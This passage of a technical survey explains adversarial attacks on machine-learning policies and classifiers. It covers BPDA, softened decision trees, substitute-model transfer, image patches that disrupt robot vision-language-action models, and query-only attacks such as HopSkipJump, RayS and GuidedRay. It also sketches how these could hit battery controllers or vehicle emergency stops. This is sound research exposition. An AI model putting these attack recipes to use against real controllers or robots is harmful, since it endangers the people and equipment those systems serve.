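The rows aren't comparable with each other. The supervised network did better under APGD-CE than under plain PGD, even though APGD-CE is the stronger method, which suggests that the budgets or norms differed. The two networks can be compared within a row, and only one row shows a large advantage.

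An attacker who knew how the victim network had been trained would use the supervised network's gradient, which would reduce the victim's accuracy to 8.3%. The victim therefore shows the second of the five signs. It also shows the fifth, because raising the L2 budget from 1 to 7 lowered its accuracy only from 70% to 56%. A budget of 7 is very large for these images, equivalent to changing every pixel value by an eighth of its range.

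Zou and colleagues traced the effect to PGD's path. On the supervised network, the gradients at successive steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). The other network also had gradients, but they were misleading. Their cosine was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. Two steps of length 0.3 cover a distance of 0.57 in the first case and 0.38 in the second, and the difference builds up over 250 steps. The second network's gradients were also about a sixth as large, so each step gained less.

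Training a policy by reinforcement learning does not generally make it hard to attack with gradients. Huang and colleagues attacked Atari players trained this way in 2017, and a single step along the sign of the gradient was often enough to halve their return. The size of the effect also depends on the network. An ordinary supervised ResNet-18, a deeper design, kept 46% accuracy under the same L2 attack. Zou and colleagues credit its architecture, but when an undefended network survives so large a budget, it may equally be because the attack was working poorly.

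Adding adversarial training changed more than the gradient. Networks trained with both methods kept 32% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 20% for supervised networks with the same adversarial training. They kept 31% accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from the ordinary supervised network. Neither attack uses the victim's gradient, so gradient masking cannot account for these gains. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where the combination scored 15% under Square Attack, compared with 14% for supervised adversarial training. It also did slightly worse than supervised adversarial training under APGD-CE, and its accuracy on unaltered images was about seven points lower.

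## Using a differentiable substitute for the victim

If the victim is not differentiable, an attacker can compute gradients through a similar model that is. An attacker with full access to the victim can keep most of it and replace only the step that blocks the gradient. With less access, the attacker has to build or borrow a whole substitute model, and a perturbation that produces the target action on the substitute may produce a different action on the victim.

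### Replacing one step

Athalye and colleagues broke several of the image defences described earlier with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a policy first puts the observation $x$ through a non-differentiable step $g$, such as rounding, and then computes a score with a differentiable function $f$. The forward pass computes the score $f(g(x))$ from the observation. The backward pass works back from the score to its derivative with respect to $x$. BPDA runs the real $g$ forwards but, on the backward pass, uses the derivative of a smooth function $h$ that approximates $g$. With one reading, this gives

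$$\frac{d}{dx}f(g(x))\approx f'(g(x))\,h'(x).$$

Rounding leaves a reading close to its original value, so the attacker can use $h(x)=x$. Then $h'(x)=1$, and the estimate is the slope of $f$ at the rounded reading.

For example, suppose a controller rounds the price to the nearest 0.1 and charges the battery if the score $f(z)=0.38-z$ is positive, where $z$ is the rounded price. At a price of 0.42, the score is −0.02, so the battery is idle. The true derivative of the score with respect to the price is zero there, but BPDA gives −1, so an attacker who wants the battery to charge lowers the price reading, here in steps of 0.02.

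| Price reading | Rounded price | Real score | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.4 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.4 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.38 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The last column shows why the forward pass has to use the real step. An attacker who left out the rounding would stop at 0.36, where the real controller is still idle. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend, a defence that uses a generative model to clean each image before classifying it. With BPDA, they reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by PixelDefend from 95% to 9% at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

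The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each iteration, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary gradient attack. It succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, which rebuilds each image with a generative network. If the non-differentiable operation is also random, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs.

### Softening a decision tree

In a decision tree every split blocks the gradient, so the attacker has to smooth all of them. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replace each test "is $x_j$ greater than $v$?" with a weight between 0 and 1:

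$$q(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_j-v)/(\tau s_j)}},$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$ in the training data and $\tau$ is a "temperature" that sets how soft the split is. The observation now goes down both branches, with weight $q$ on one and $1-q$ on the other. The tree's output is the average of its leaves, each weighted by the product of the weights along its path. *FOCUS* (2019) had already put sigmoids, the S-shaped functions used here, into trained trees for a harmless purpose: finding counterfactual explanations, which show what change to an input would have altered a decision.

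The earlier rule charges the battery when the price is below 0.30. Suppose the reading is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.1.

| Temperature | Weight on charging | Slope of that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | −2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | −0.25 |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At a temperature of 0.01 the softened rule is almost as flat as the original, so the gradient is useless. A high temperature gives a clear slope but distorts the decision regions. For example, the earlier controller that also requires the battery to be less than 0.80 full will charge when the readings are 0.29 and 0.79. At a temperature of 1, with both standard deviations at 0.1, each condition gets a weight of about 0.52, and the product of the weights is only 0.28. The softened controller stays idle, so an attacker who wanted to stop the charging would wrongly conclude that no perturbation was needed.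 At a temperature of 0.1 the product is 0.53, and both controllers charge.

Castiglione and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on two kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and XGBoost models, that classified tabular data. They limited how far each feature could move in percentile rank, so a budget of 0.2 let a feature at its median move anywhere between its 30th and 70th percentiles. At that budget, the attack cut a random forest's accuracy on breast cancer data from 95% to about 7%, while random changes within the same limits left it at 90%.

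The attack was less effective against an XGBoost model of credit risk. It lowered accuracy from 75% to 42%, while GenAttack, a genetic search that uses only queries, lowered it to 25%. Even softened trees have nearly flat regions where a gradient search gets stuck. Adding random noise to one feature at each step lowered accuracy further, to 36%. The main advantage of softening was speed, since the attack ran more than 100 times faster than GenAttack on random forests. The best temperature varied with the data, and on the credit data a temperature of 1 produced adversarial examples that fooled the softened trees but not the real ones. An attacker with full access can detect these failures by running each candidate through the real trees.

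### Imitating the whole victim

BPDA and softened trees both require the victim's parameters. An attacker who has only a record of its behaviour can train a substitute for the entire policy:

1. Collect pairs of observations and actions, $(o_i,a_i)$.
2. Train a network $\hat\pi$ to predict the actions, by minimising $-\sum_i\log\hat\pi(a_i\mid o_i)$.
3. Use $\hat\pi$'s gradient to find a perturbation.
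4. Apply the perturbation to the observation that the victim receives.

These steps don't depend on how the victim chooses its actions, so in principle the victim could be a decision tree or a planner.

An early version was the "policy induction" attack, which Behzadan and Munir carried out in 2017 on a DQN agent that was still learning to play Pong. DQN moves its estimate of an action's value towards

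$$r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a'),$$

where $\hat Q$ is an older copy of the agent's own network. The attacker trained a replica on the victim's experience and altered each new screen so that the replica's $\hat Q$ ranked the attacker's chosen action highest. Because the victim also learned from the altered screens, the attack could change its later behaviour too. The attacker chose actions with a policy trained to lose, and the victim's score fell and stayed low. The attacker had to know the game's reward and roughly how often the victim updated $\hat Q$, and had to alter each screen before the victim processed it.

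These experiments show that attacks built on a replica can harm the victim, but not how often they make it take the action the attacker chose. When Behzadan and Munir had access to the victim's own network, one of the two gradient methods they tested always made it take a randomly chosen target action. They also applied the perturbations to a second network trained on the same experience and report that more than 70% "also affect" it, but not how often it took the target action.

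The snooping attack by Inkawhich and colleagues in 2019 needed only recorded behaviour. It was untargeted, and its victims were DQN and PPO agents already trained on four Atari games. The substitute was a smaller network than the victim's, trained on batches of 100,000 recorded observations. Surprisingly, iterative attacks did little better than a single gradient step. The researchers suggest that extra steps overfit the perturbation to the substitute, making it less effective against the victim.

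Later work studied defences and new victims. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, trained DQN agents with random noise in their weights and found that attacks computed on a replica did less damage in three Atari games. They attribute this to poorer transfer from the replica, but the noise also reduced the damage from attacks with full access to the agent, so the agents may have been more robust in general. Broda-Milian and colleagues used an imitator to attack battery controllers. *SEBA* trains a substitute critic, a network that estimates future reward, instead of imitating the policy. Attackers of robots can often skip imitation because many robot policies are fine-tuned from public models.

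### Why a chosen action transfers less reliably

A perturbation transfers if it works on the victim as well as on the substitute. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so for any set of perturbations, the targeted success rate can't exceed the untargeted rate. It can be much lower because the substitute and the victim may stop choosing the original action at about the same point but switch to different actions.

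Suppose a substitute's scores for three actions match the victim's at the original observation. The attacker moves the observation a distance $s$ in a fixed direction, and the scores change as follows.

| Action | Substitute's score | Victim's score |
|---|---|---|
| A (original) | $1$ | $1$ |
| B | $0.5+s$ | $0.5+1.5s$ |
| C (target) | $0.2+2s$ | $0.2+1.5s$ |

At $s=0.6$, the substitute gives C a score of 1.4 and B a score of 1.1, so it chooses C. The victim's scores for B and C are swapped, so it chooses B. The untargeted attack has therefore transferred, but the targeted attack has not. Moving further in the same direction won't help, because the victim scores B above C at every distance. This cannot happen with only two actions, because the targeted and untargeted goals are then the same.

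To measure transfer separately from the strength of the attack, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) counts only the perturbations that worked on the substitute. Adapted to policies, with $x'$ as the altered observation and $t$ as the target, the untargeted and targeted transfer rates are

$$P\big(\pi(x')\neq\pi(x)\mid\hat\pi(x')\neq\hat\pi(x)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\pi(x')=t\mid\hat\pi(x')=t\big).$$

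Without this condition, a low success rate on the victim could simply mean that the attack was weak on the substitute.

The success rate of targeted transfer also varies greatly with the target. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) made targeted adversarial images with CLIP, a public model that links images and text, and tested them on image classifiers. One classifier labelled 95% of the images aimed at "bicycle" as bicycles, but only 15% of those aimed at "road" as roads. The paper attributes this to classifiers recognising some classes by features that are hard to imitate, such as particular colours. The victim's architecture also matters, since a vision transformer labelled 93% of the "road" images as roads.

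### Patches made on a public robot model

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a threat in which an attacker uses a public vision-language-action model (VLA) to make an image patch. The same patch then disrupts robots running models that others have fine-tuned from that VLA, even on tasks the attacker doesn't know about.

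Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, computed patches on one version of OpenVLA, a public model, and tested them on 11 other models in the LIBERO simulator. Three were versions of OpenVLA trained for other tasks, and eight came from two families with different designs, UniVLA and CronusVLA. Each patch covered 5% of the image. The table gives average failure rates in per cent, calculated from the results for each model. Of the earlier attacks, it includes the untargeted one and the targeted one with the highest average failure rates. Both manipulate the same three components of the robot's action.

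| Patch | Substitute itself | Other OpenVLA models | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 29 | 5 | 8 |
| Earlier untargeted attack | 100 | 96 | 18 | 13 |
| Earlier targeted attack | 99 | 73 | 23 | 11 |
| VLA-Hijack (untargeted) | 100 | 100 | 74 | 21 |

The earlier attacks were equally strong on the substitute, so the 23-point difference on the other OpenVLA models comes from how well they transferred. Neither attack transferred well to the other two families, though the targeted attack did slightly better on UniVLA.

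Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, report a similar gap between closely related models. When the substitute performed the long tasks it was trained on, targeted patches caused an average failure rate of 98% and untargeted patches 100%. On a victim fine-tuned for the same tasks, four untargeted patches still caused failure rates of 96–97%, but two targeted patches caused only 75% and 38%.

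Neither comparison measures how often the victim took the target action. A targeted patch that makes the robot take some other wrong action still counts as a success if the task fails, so the true rate of targeted transfer may be much lower than these figures. The figures do show that targeted patches lose more of their effect than untargeted ones when transferred to a closely related model.

#### How the newer patches transfer

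VLA-Hijack and UPA-RFAS (Lu et al.) are both untargeted attacks. They change how the model represents the image instead of aiming for a particular output, because different VLAs encode actions differently but may process images similarly.

VLA-Hijack exploits the robot's need to find its own arm in the camera image. It optimises a patch so that the model's internal features register the patch as an arm and no longer register the real one. The model then appears to plan its movements from the wrong starting point. A plain picture of an arm has some of the same effect. When Fu and colleagues made patches from real-world images and tested them in simulation, the picture caused an average failure rate of 23% across 12 models, compared with 18–21% for earlier optimised attacks and 16% for random noise. VLA-Hijack averaged 64%, ranging from 11% for one CronusVLA model to 100% for two other models.

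UPA-RFAS moves the substitute's visual features as far as possible from their normal values. Lu and colleagues assume that a matrix $A$ converts the substitute's features into the victim's, with an error that the patch changes by at most $e$. If the patch shifts the substitute's features by $\Delta u$, the shift in the victim's features, $\Delta v$, satisfies

$$\|\Delta v\|_2\ge\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta u\|_2-e,$$

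where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any direction. A large enough shift on the substitute therefore forces a shift on the victim. The bound is weak if $A$ nearly flattens some direction or the error is large, and in their measurements a linear conversion explained only about 65% of the variation in the victim's features. It also gives no information about which action the victim will take, so it supports an untargeted attack but not a targeted one.

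They computed one patch from simulated images and another from real-world images, and tested both in LIBERO. The victims were five versions of OpenVLA-oft, a faster successor to OpenVLA, and π0, a VLA with a different design and training. One version of OpenVLA-oft was trained on all four groups of tasks, and the other four were specialised. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

| Victim | No attack | Patch from simulated images | Patch from real-world images |
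|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft, all tasks | 1.8 | 94.3 | 59.8 |
| OpenVLA-oft, specialised | 3.0 | 56.5 | 38.5 |
| π0 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 16.5 |

As with VLA-Hijack, the patches worked well on models closely related to the substitute and much less well on a model with a different design. In a small test on a physical robot, with three tasks repeated three times, the robot failed every attempt.

Lu and colleagues say that their UPA-RFAS patch avoids imitating objects such as the robot's gripper. However, *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* found that UPA-RFAS patches, like earlier ones, produce robot-like features inside the model. This fits Fu and colleagues' explanation that the robot's view of its own arm is a weakness many VLAs share.

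### Actions that rarely appear in the record

An imitator is least reliable where the record has few examples, which is often the case for an unusual target action. Suppose a vehicle makes an emergency stop in 20 of 100,000 recorded steps. An imitator that never predicts a stop can still be 99.98% accurate on that record. One that does predict stops has only 20 examples of a stop from which to learn which observations trigger it. A gradient search for the stop will follow the imitator's estimate of that boundary, which may lead to observations unlike any in the record. If the vehicle never made an emergency stop during recording, the imitator has no examples of the target action.

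An untargeted attacker depends less on these rare cases, because the nearest boundary often separates two common actions and the imitator has many examples on both sides. The imitator's high overall accuracy is therefore better evidence that an untargeted attack will transfer than that a particular targeted attack will.

In the snooping experiments, Inkawhich and colleagues wanted to attack only at critical moments, but they could not identify those moments using substitutes that had learned from one policy's behaviour. They had to add a network that predicted the next screen for each possible action and another that estimated the reward to follow. This attack did better than one at random moments but worse than one that used an agent trained in the game.

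None of these imitation experiments measured how success varies with the rarity of the target action, and all their victims were neural networks. An imitator may have more trouble with a decision tree, because a smooth network can only approximate the tree's sharp thresholds. An attacker who can query the victim can test a perturbation before using it and add the victim's response to the training data. An attacker with only old records can't tell whether the perturbation produces the target action until the victim acts on it.

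## Finding a chosen action when only the action is visible

An attacker who can query the victim does not need a substitute model, even with hard-label access. Because small changes to the observation rarely change the action, hard-label attacks measure how far the observation must move in a given direction before the target action appears, then search for a direction in which that distance is shorter. Researchers developed these attacks on image classifiers, where the predicted class corresponds to the action.

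### Turning answers into a distance

Start at the observation $x$ and move in a direction $\theta$. The distance at which the target action $t$ first appears is

$$g_t(\theta)=\inf\Big\{\lambda>0:\pi\Big(x+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\Big)=t\Big\}.$$

If the target never appears in that direction, the distance is infinite. An untargeted attack replaces the condition "equals $t$" with "differs from $a_0$". Cheng and colleagues introduced both versions in 2018 for the OPT attack. The smallest value of $g_t$ over all directions is the distance $d_t$ defined earlier, so the attacker can search for the best direction instead of the best perturbation.

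In the earlier three-action example, the policy chooses A at (0, 0). Suppose the target is C. The policy first chooses C at a distance of 0.8 in the direction (0, 1). It never chooses C along the diagonal (1, 1), because B's score rises faster than C's.

A single query shows only whether one point on the line produces the target action. Bisection uses several queries to estimate the distance at which that action first appears. For example, an attacker might have found the target action at a distance of 0.8 in some direction when it first appears at 0.53.

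| Query | Distance tried | Target? | Crossing lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | No | 0.4 and 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.5 and 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.525 | No | 0.525 and 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.5375 | Yes | 0.525 and 0.5375 |
| 7 | 0.53125 | Yes | 0.525 and 0.53125 |

Each query halves the interval, so its width after $n$ queries is $0.8/2^n$. Narrowing it to within 0.01 takes seven queries, since six leave a width of 0.0125 and seven leave 0.00625. The attacker keeps the upper end, 0.53125, because the victim chose the target there.

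Bisection finds a crossing, but not necessarily the first one. If the target action had also appeared between 0.10 and 0.15, the seven queries above would have missed it. Such misses are more likely when actions are graded. For example, a battery controller may go from idling to slow charging to fast charging as the price reading falls, so it charges slowly only within a band of readings. When OPT has no earlier distance to work from, it moves outwards in small equal steps until the target action appears before bisecting. It can still miss a band narrower than its step.

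### From the Boundary Attack to RayS

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not compute this distance. It starts from an input that already meets the attacker's goal, however different from the original, and works its way back:

1. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original the same.
2. If the result still meets the goal, take a small step towards the original.
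3. Keep the new point if it also meets the goal, and otherwise return to the previous one.

The attack adjusts the size of its random steps until about half of them succeed, as they would if the boundary were flat. It works with any yes-or-no condition, so it can handle a single target or a group of targets without modification. In one targeted run, it started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the image showed a cat with no trace of the dog, but the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

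The perturbations were about as small as those of gradient attacks, but the attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge against an ImageNet classifier, partly because a rejected step provides almost no information.

OPT added a quantity to minimise. It measures the distance $g$ in one direction, turns the direction slightly at random, and measures again. If $u$ is the random change and $\beta$ is a small number (0.005 in the experiments), then

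$$\frac{g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u$$

estimates how the distance changes with the direction. OPT averages 20 such estimates and turns the direction to shorten the distance. The victim does not need a gradient, because the slope is that of $g$ and not of the policy. In targeted attacks on a neural classifier of handwritten digits, OPT reached an average L2 perturbation of 1.77 with about 58,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 1.87 after 192,000. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, OPT had no such advantage.

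Cheng and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks on gradient-boosted trees, ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. On data from simulated particle collisions, the average perturbation fell from 0.35 after 4,229 queries to 0.17 after 29,598. These data have only two classes, so the result also counts as a targeted success. On handwritten digits, the average perturbation was 0.56 after about 12,000 queries and barely fell after that. The neural digit classifier needed a perturbation of 1.01, nearly twice as large.

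OPT's proof of convergence assumes that the distance changes smoothly with the direction. With trees it may not, since a direction that just misses a leaf can have a much larger distance than one that just hits it. The experiment shows that the method can still work on trees, though an attacker who can read the thresholds has more direct ways to search the trees.

Each of OPT's estimates requires a new bisection. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, avoided this cost by estimating a direction from single queries. Their attack bisects once to reach a point $z$ on the edge of the wanted region, then tests $B$ random points around it and computes

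$$v=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(z+\delta u_b)\,u_b ,$$

where each $u_b$ is a random direction, $\delta$ is a small distance, and $\phi$ is 1 if the point meets the attacker's goal and −1 if it does not. Failed points therefore contribute as much information as successful ones.

In one round of this attack on the three-action policy, the target is C and the search has reached (−0.6, 0.8), on the edge of C's region and at an L2 distance of 1 from the original. The attacker tests four directions, (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The two that raise $x_2$ produce C and the two that lower it produce A. Adding the successful directions, subtracting the failed ones and dividing by four gives (0, 0.8), which points straight up, the direction in which C's lead over A grows fastest. Moving up by 0.4 leads to (−0.6, 1.2), and bisecting back towards the original leads to (−0.4, 0.8),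 at a distance of 0.89. The real attack tests at least 100 points per round.

With 5,000 queries per image, HopSkipJump's untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier reached a median L2 perturbation of 2.3, compared with 32 for the Boundary Attack. The untargeted attack also worked on a model that turned every pixel of a digit black or white and then classified the result with a random forest. With the threshold at 0.5, its median perturbation was 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's was still 5 after 25,000.

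*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches for an attack direction without estimating gradients. Under an L∞ budget, gradient attacks mostly end up moving every feature to its limit, up or down, so RayS considers only directions made of +1s and −1s. It starts with every feature going up, flips the signs of a block of features, and keeps the flip if it shortens the distance to the decision boundary. The blocks get smaller as the search continues.

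Before bisecting along a flipped direction, RayS submits one query at the shortest distance found so far. If that query fails, RayS drops the direction without running the full bisection. This shortcut assumes that a line stays in the wanted region once it enters, which is riskier for a narrow target than for an untargeted attack. Chen and Gu designed RayS for untargeted attacks. On several image classifiers that their designers had reported as robust, it lowered accuracy by up to 28 percentage points more than PGD did, so it can also reveal gradient masking.

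### Faster searches

Later attacks are designed to get more information from each query. *ADBA* (2024) compares two sign directions without measuring the exact distance to the decision boundary along either. It shortens the perturbation along both until one stops working or the attack reaches a step limit.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, December 2025) adds momentum to OPT's approach. Its attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a running record of past moves and estimates the slope at a direction slightly ahead of the current one. A variant, PARS-OPT, also uses gradients from substitute models. The table gives the average L2 perturbation on 1,000 ImageNet images against Inception-v4, a neural classifier.

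| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 24.0 |
| ARS-OPT, searching fewer dimensions | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 15.4 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.9 | 3.1 | 43.9 | 17.2 |

At 2,000 queries, adding two substitutes to ARS-OPT reduced the untargeted perturbation by 79% but the targeted one by only 33%. Against a second victim with a different architecture, the reductions were 70% for untargeted and 6% for targeted. This fits the earlier evidence that substitutes are less useful for causing a chosen action than for causing any change of action.

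*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) improved the starting direction. Its untargeted attack, DPAttack, derives the direction from the mix of coarse and fine patterns in the original image, without any queries. On one image classifier, this direction reached a wrong class at an average L∞ distance of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for random noise and 0.518 for RayS's starting direction. The attack then flips the sign of whole runs of neighbouring pixels that already share one. For an ImageNet picture, this leaves roughly 6,000 to 20,000 units to search instead of about 150,000 pixel values. The starting direction exploits patterns that image classifiers are generally sensitive to, so it helps the attacker leave the original class but does not indicate where a chosen class lies.

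### The starting-point problem

An untargeted attack can begin from almost any large disturbance. The Boundary Attack submits random noise until the victim's answer changes, and HopSkipJump blends more and more noise into the image. Random noise is much less likely to produce one chosen class out of 1,000 than any wrong class. A failed attempt also doesn't show how close it came to the target, because $g_t$ is infinite in every direction that misses it.

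A targeted attack usually starts from an input that already produces the target, such as a photograph of the target class. The attack then doesn't have to search for such an input, but its starting point may be very far from the original. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median targeted perturbation was 1.6 times its untargeted one on CIFAR-10. The ratio was about 5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 13 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger images. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger targeted perturbations partly to the narrower goal and partly to the arbitrary starting picture, which can trap the search near a poor solution.

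An attacker who has a reference, meaning an input that already produces the target action, can build a sign direction from it by using +1 for each feature where the reference is above the original and −1 where it is below. This discards the sizes of the differences, so a line from the original in that direction may miss the reference and the whole target region. In the three-action example, the policy chooses C at both (−0.1, 1.2) and (0.1, 1.2). The first reference gives the direction (−1, 1), which reaches C at a distance of 0.8. The second gives (1, 1), which never reaches C.

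### GuidedRay

*GuidedRay* (Yuan et al., September 2026) focuses on finding a direction that reaches the target. Yuan and colleagues first measured how often a sign direction reaches it, using 5,000 images from each dataset and trying 200 distances along every direction.

| Dataset | Direction from an unrelated reference | Direction from a target reference |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
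| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

A target reference helps most where there are many classes, but even then it usually fails. An attacker can try many directions, and is more likely to find one that works if they are varied. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions derived from target references. At least one direction worked in 98% of the varied sets, compared with 73% of the sets whose directions were very similar, although a single direction was only slightly more likely to succeed in the varied sets (40% against 38%).

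The attack combines these two findings:

1. Pick a reference and alter it at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours.
2. For each pixel value, record whether the altered reference lies above or below the original image.
3. Submit one query in the resulting direction, at the same L2 distance from the original as the altered reference.
4. If the answer is not the target, discard the direction and return to step 1.
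5. If it is the target, bisect to find the distance, then shorten it with RayS's block flips.

Step 3 may reject a direction that would have worked at another distance, but it uses only one query. The paper reports that this query confirmed 47% of reference directions on ImageNet. That is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% found by trying 200 distances, since a direction that passes at one distance should normally also pass the wider scan.

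The main tests used 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, with a randomly chosen target for each image. The attacked models were neural networks, with a ResNet-50 for each CIFAR dataset and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet. The L∞ budget was 0.03 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.2 for ImageNet, on pixel values between 0 and 1. GuidedRay and HopSkipJump each used one reference, and RayS used none. The table gives the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded within each number of queries.

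| Dataset | Attack | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RayS | 5.2 | 14.1 | 32.3 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 3.5 | 8.7 | 31.8 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | GuidedRay | 14.4 | 31.3 | 69.5 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | RayS | 0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | HopSkipJump | 0.4 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | GuidedRay | 2.3 | 5.3 | 21.6 | 30.4 |
| ImageNet | RayS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
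| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 15.0 | 18.3 | 25.5 | 35.5 |
| ImageNet | GuidedRay | 17.1 | 24.6 | 35.6 | 40.2 |

Bounce, a 2024 attack, was the strongest rival on the CIFAR datasets, with success rates of 69.5% and 26.1% after 5,000 queries. With a single reference, GuidedRay's lead at that point was modest on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Adding references made a larger difference. On ImageNet, its success rate within 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% with one reference to 57.9% with three, 71.4% with ten and 77.4% with thirty. The rival attacks had only one reference, so these higher figures don't show how much of the gain comes from GuidedRay's own method.

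Finding a starting direction was the main obstacle on ImageNet. Given up to 10,000 queries for this step alone, GuidedRay found a direction that reached the target for 42.0% of images with one reference and 75.1% with ten. The complete attack's success rates within 5,000 queries were only slightly lower, so most attacks that found a direction probably succeeded. On CIFAR-100, where the budget was much smaller, GuidedRay found a direction for 41.2% of images, but only 30.4% of attacks succeeded.

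Two further tests support this explanation. Giving RayS one direction from a target reference improved its results only modestly on CIFAR-100, so most of GuidedRay's advantage came from generating and screening many directions. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the block flips with a cruder random search, GuidedRay's success on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.0% to 69.5%, still well above RayS's 38.9%.

For untargeted attacks, GuidedRay needs no reference and makes its candidate directions by adding noise to the original image. The budgets were smaller than for targeted attacks, at 0.01 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.03 for ImageNet. After 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 56.6% of CIFAR-10 images, 75.8% of CIFAR-100 images and 93.9% of ImageNet images, compared with 54.1%, 74.3% and 93.4% for RayS. In the targeted attack on ImageNet, RayS had a success rate of zero, even though the budget was almost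 seven times as large.

Yuan and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, one by standard adversarial training and the other by a related method called TRADES. GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images against each network within 5,000 queries, compared with 81.0% against the undefended network. No rival attack exceeded 1.3%. The low rates may mean that the networks are robust or that the search is weak.

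### From classifiers to acting policies

None of these experiments attacked a policy while it was acting. The searches need only an observation and the action chosen in response, so they could in principle work on any policy with discrete actions. The main obstacle is time. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, 5,000 queries take about three minutes and the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million take eleven hours, but the photograph stays the same throughout. A battery controller that makes one decision an hour would need 208 days to answer 5,000 queries, and it would carry out the action it chose each time. Even with a private copy to query, the attacker would have to finish each search before the next decision was due.

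Repeated queries can also expose the attacker, because a service may notice a long series of nearly identical inputs. However, Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a defence that monitors the sequence of queries, never detected DPAttack. A policy that draws its actions at random creates a different problem, because the same observation can produce different actions. HopSkipJump became unstable against a classifier that randomised its decisions, until the researchers made the bisection less precise.

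In other respects a controller could be easier to attack than an ImageNet classifier. The battery controller has only 20 actions, and RayS could test flipping each of its 31 readings with as few as 31 queries. The attacker may also already have references. The 20 recorded emergency stops in the earlier vehicle example were too few to train a reliable imitator, but each could serve as a starting point for a targeted search. Some of GuidedRay's ways of varying a reference, such as rotation and colour changes, make no sense for sensor readings, so the attacker would need others, such as adding noise that keeps each reading plausible. If the record doesn't show the policy choosing the target action, the attacker has no reference and must find the target region by trial and error.

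## Continuous actions and trained attackers

Hard-label attacks have to measure distances because a discrete action reveals little. A robot arm's policy instead outputs a list of numbers, such as how far to move and turn, and almost any change to the camera image changes those numbers slightly. An attacker with a target action can therefore check whether each change to the image brought the robot's action closer to the target, without seeing the policy's scores or gradients.

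### The action as a graded score

Let $a(x)$ be the victim's action on observation $x$, and $a^*$ the target. The attacker can score any observation by the squared distance

$$L(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\big(a_i(x)-a^*_i\big)^2 ,$$

where the weight $w_i$ sets how much component $i$ of the action matters. An attacker with full access can differentiate this loss, as one of the attacks in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* does. An attacker who sees only actions cannot, but can still calculate the loss for every observation it submits.

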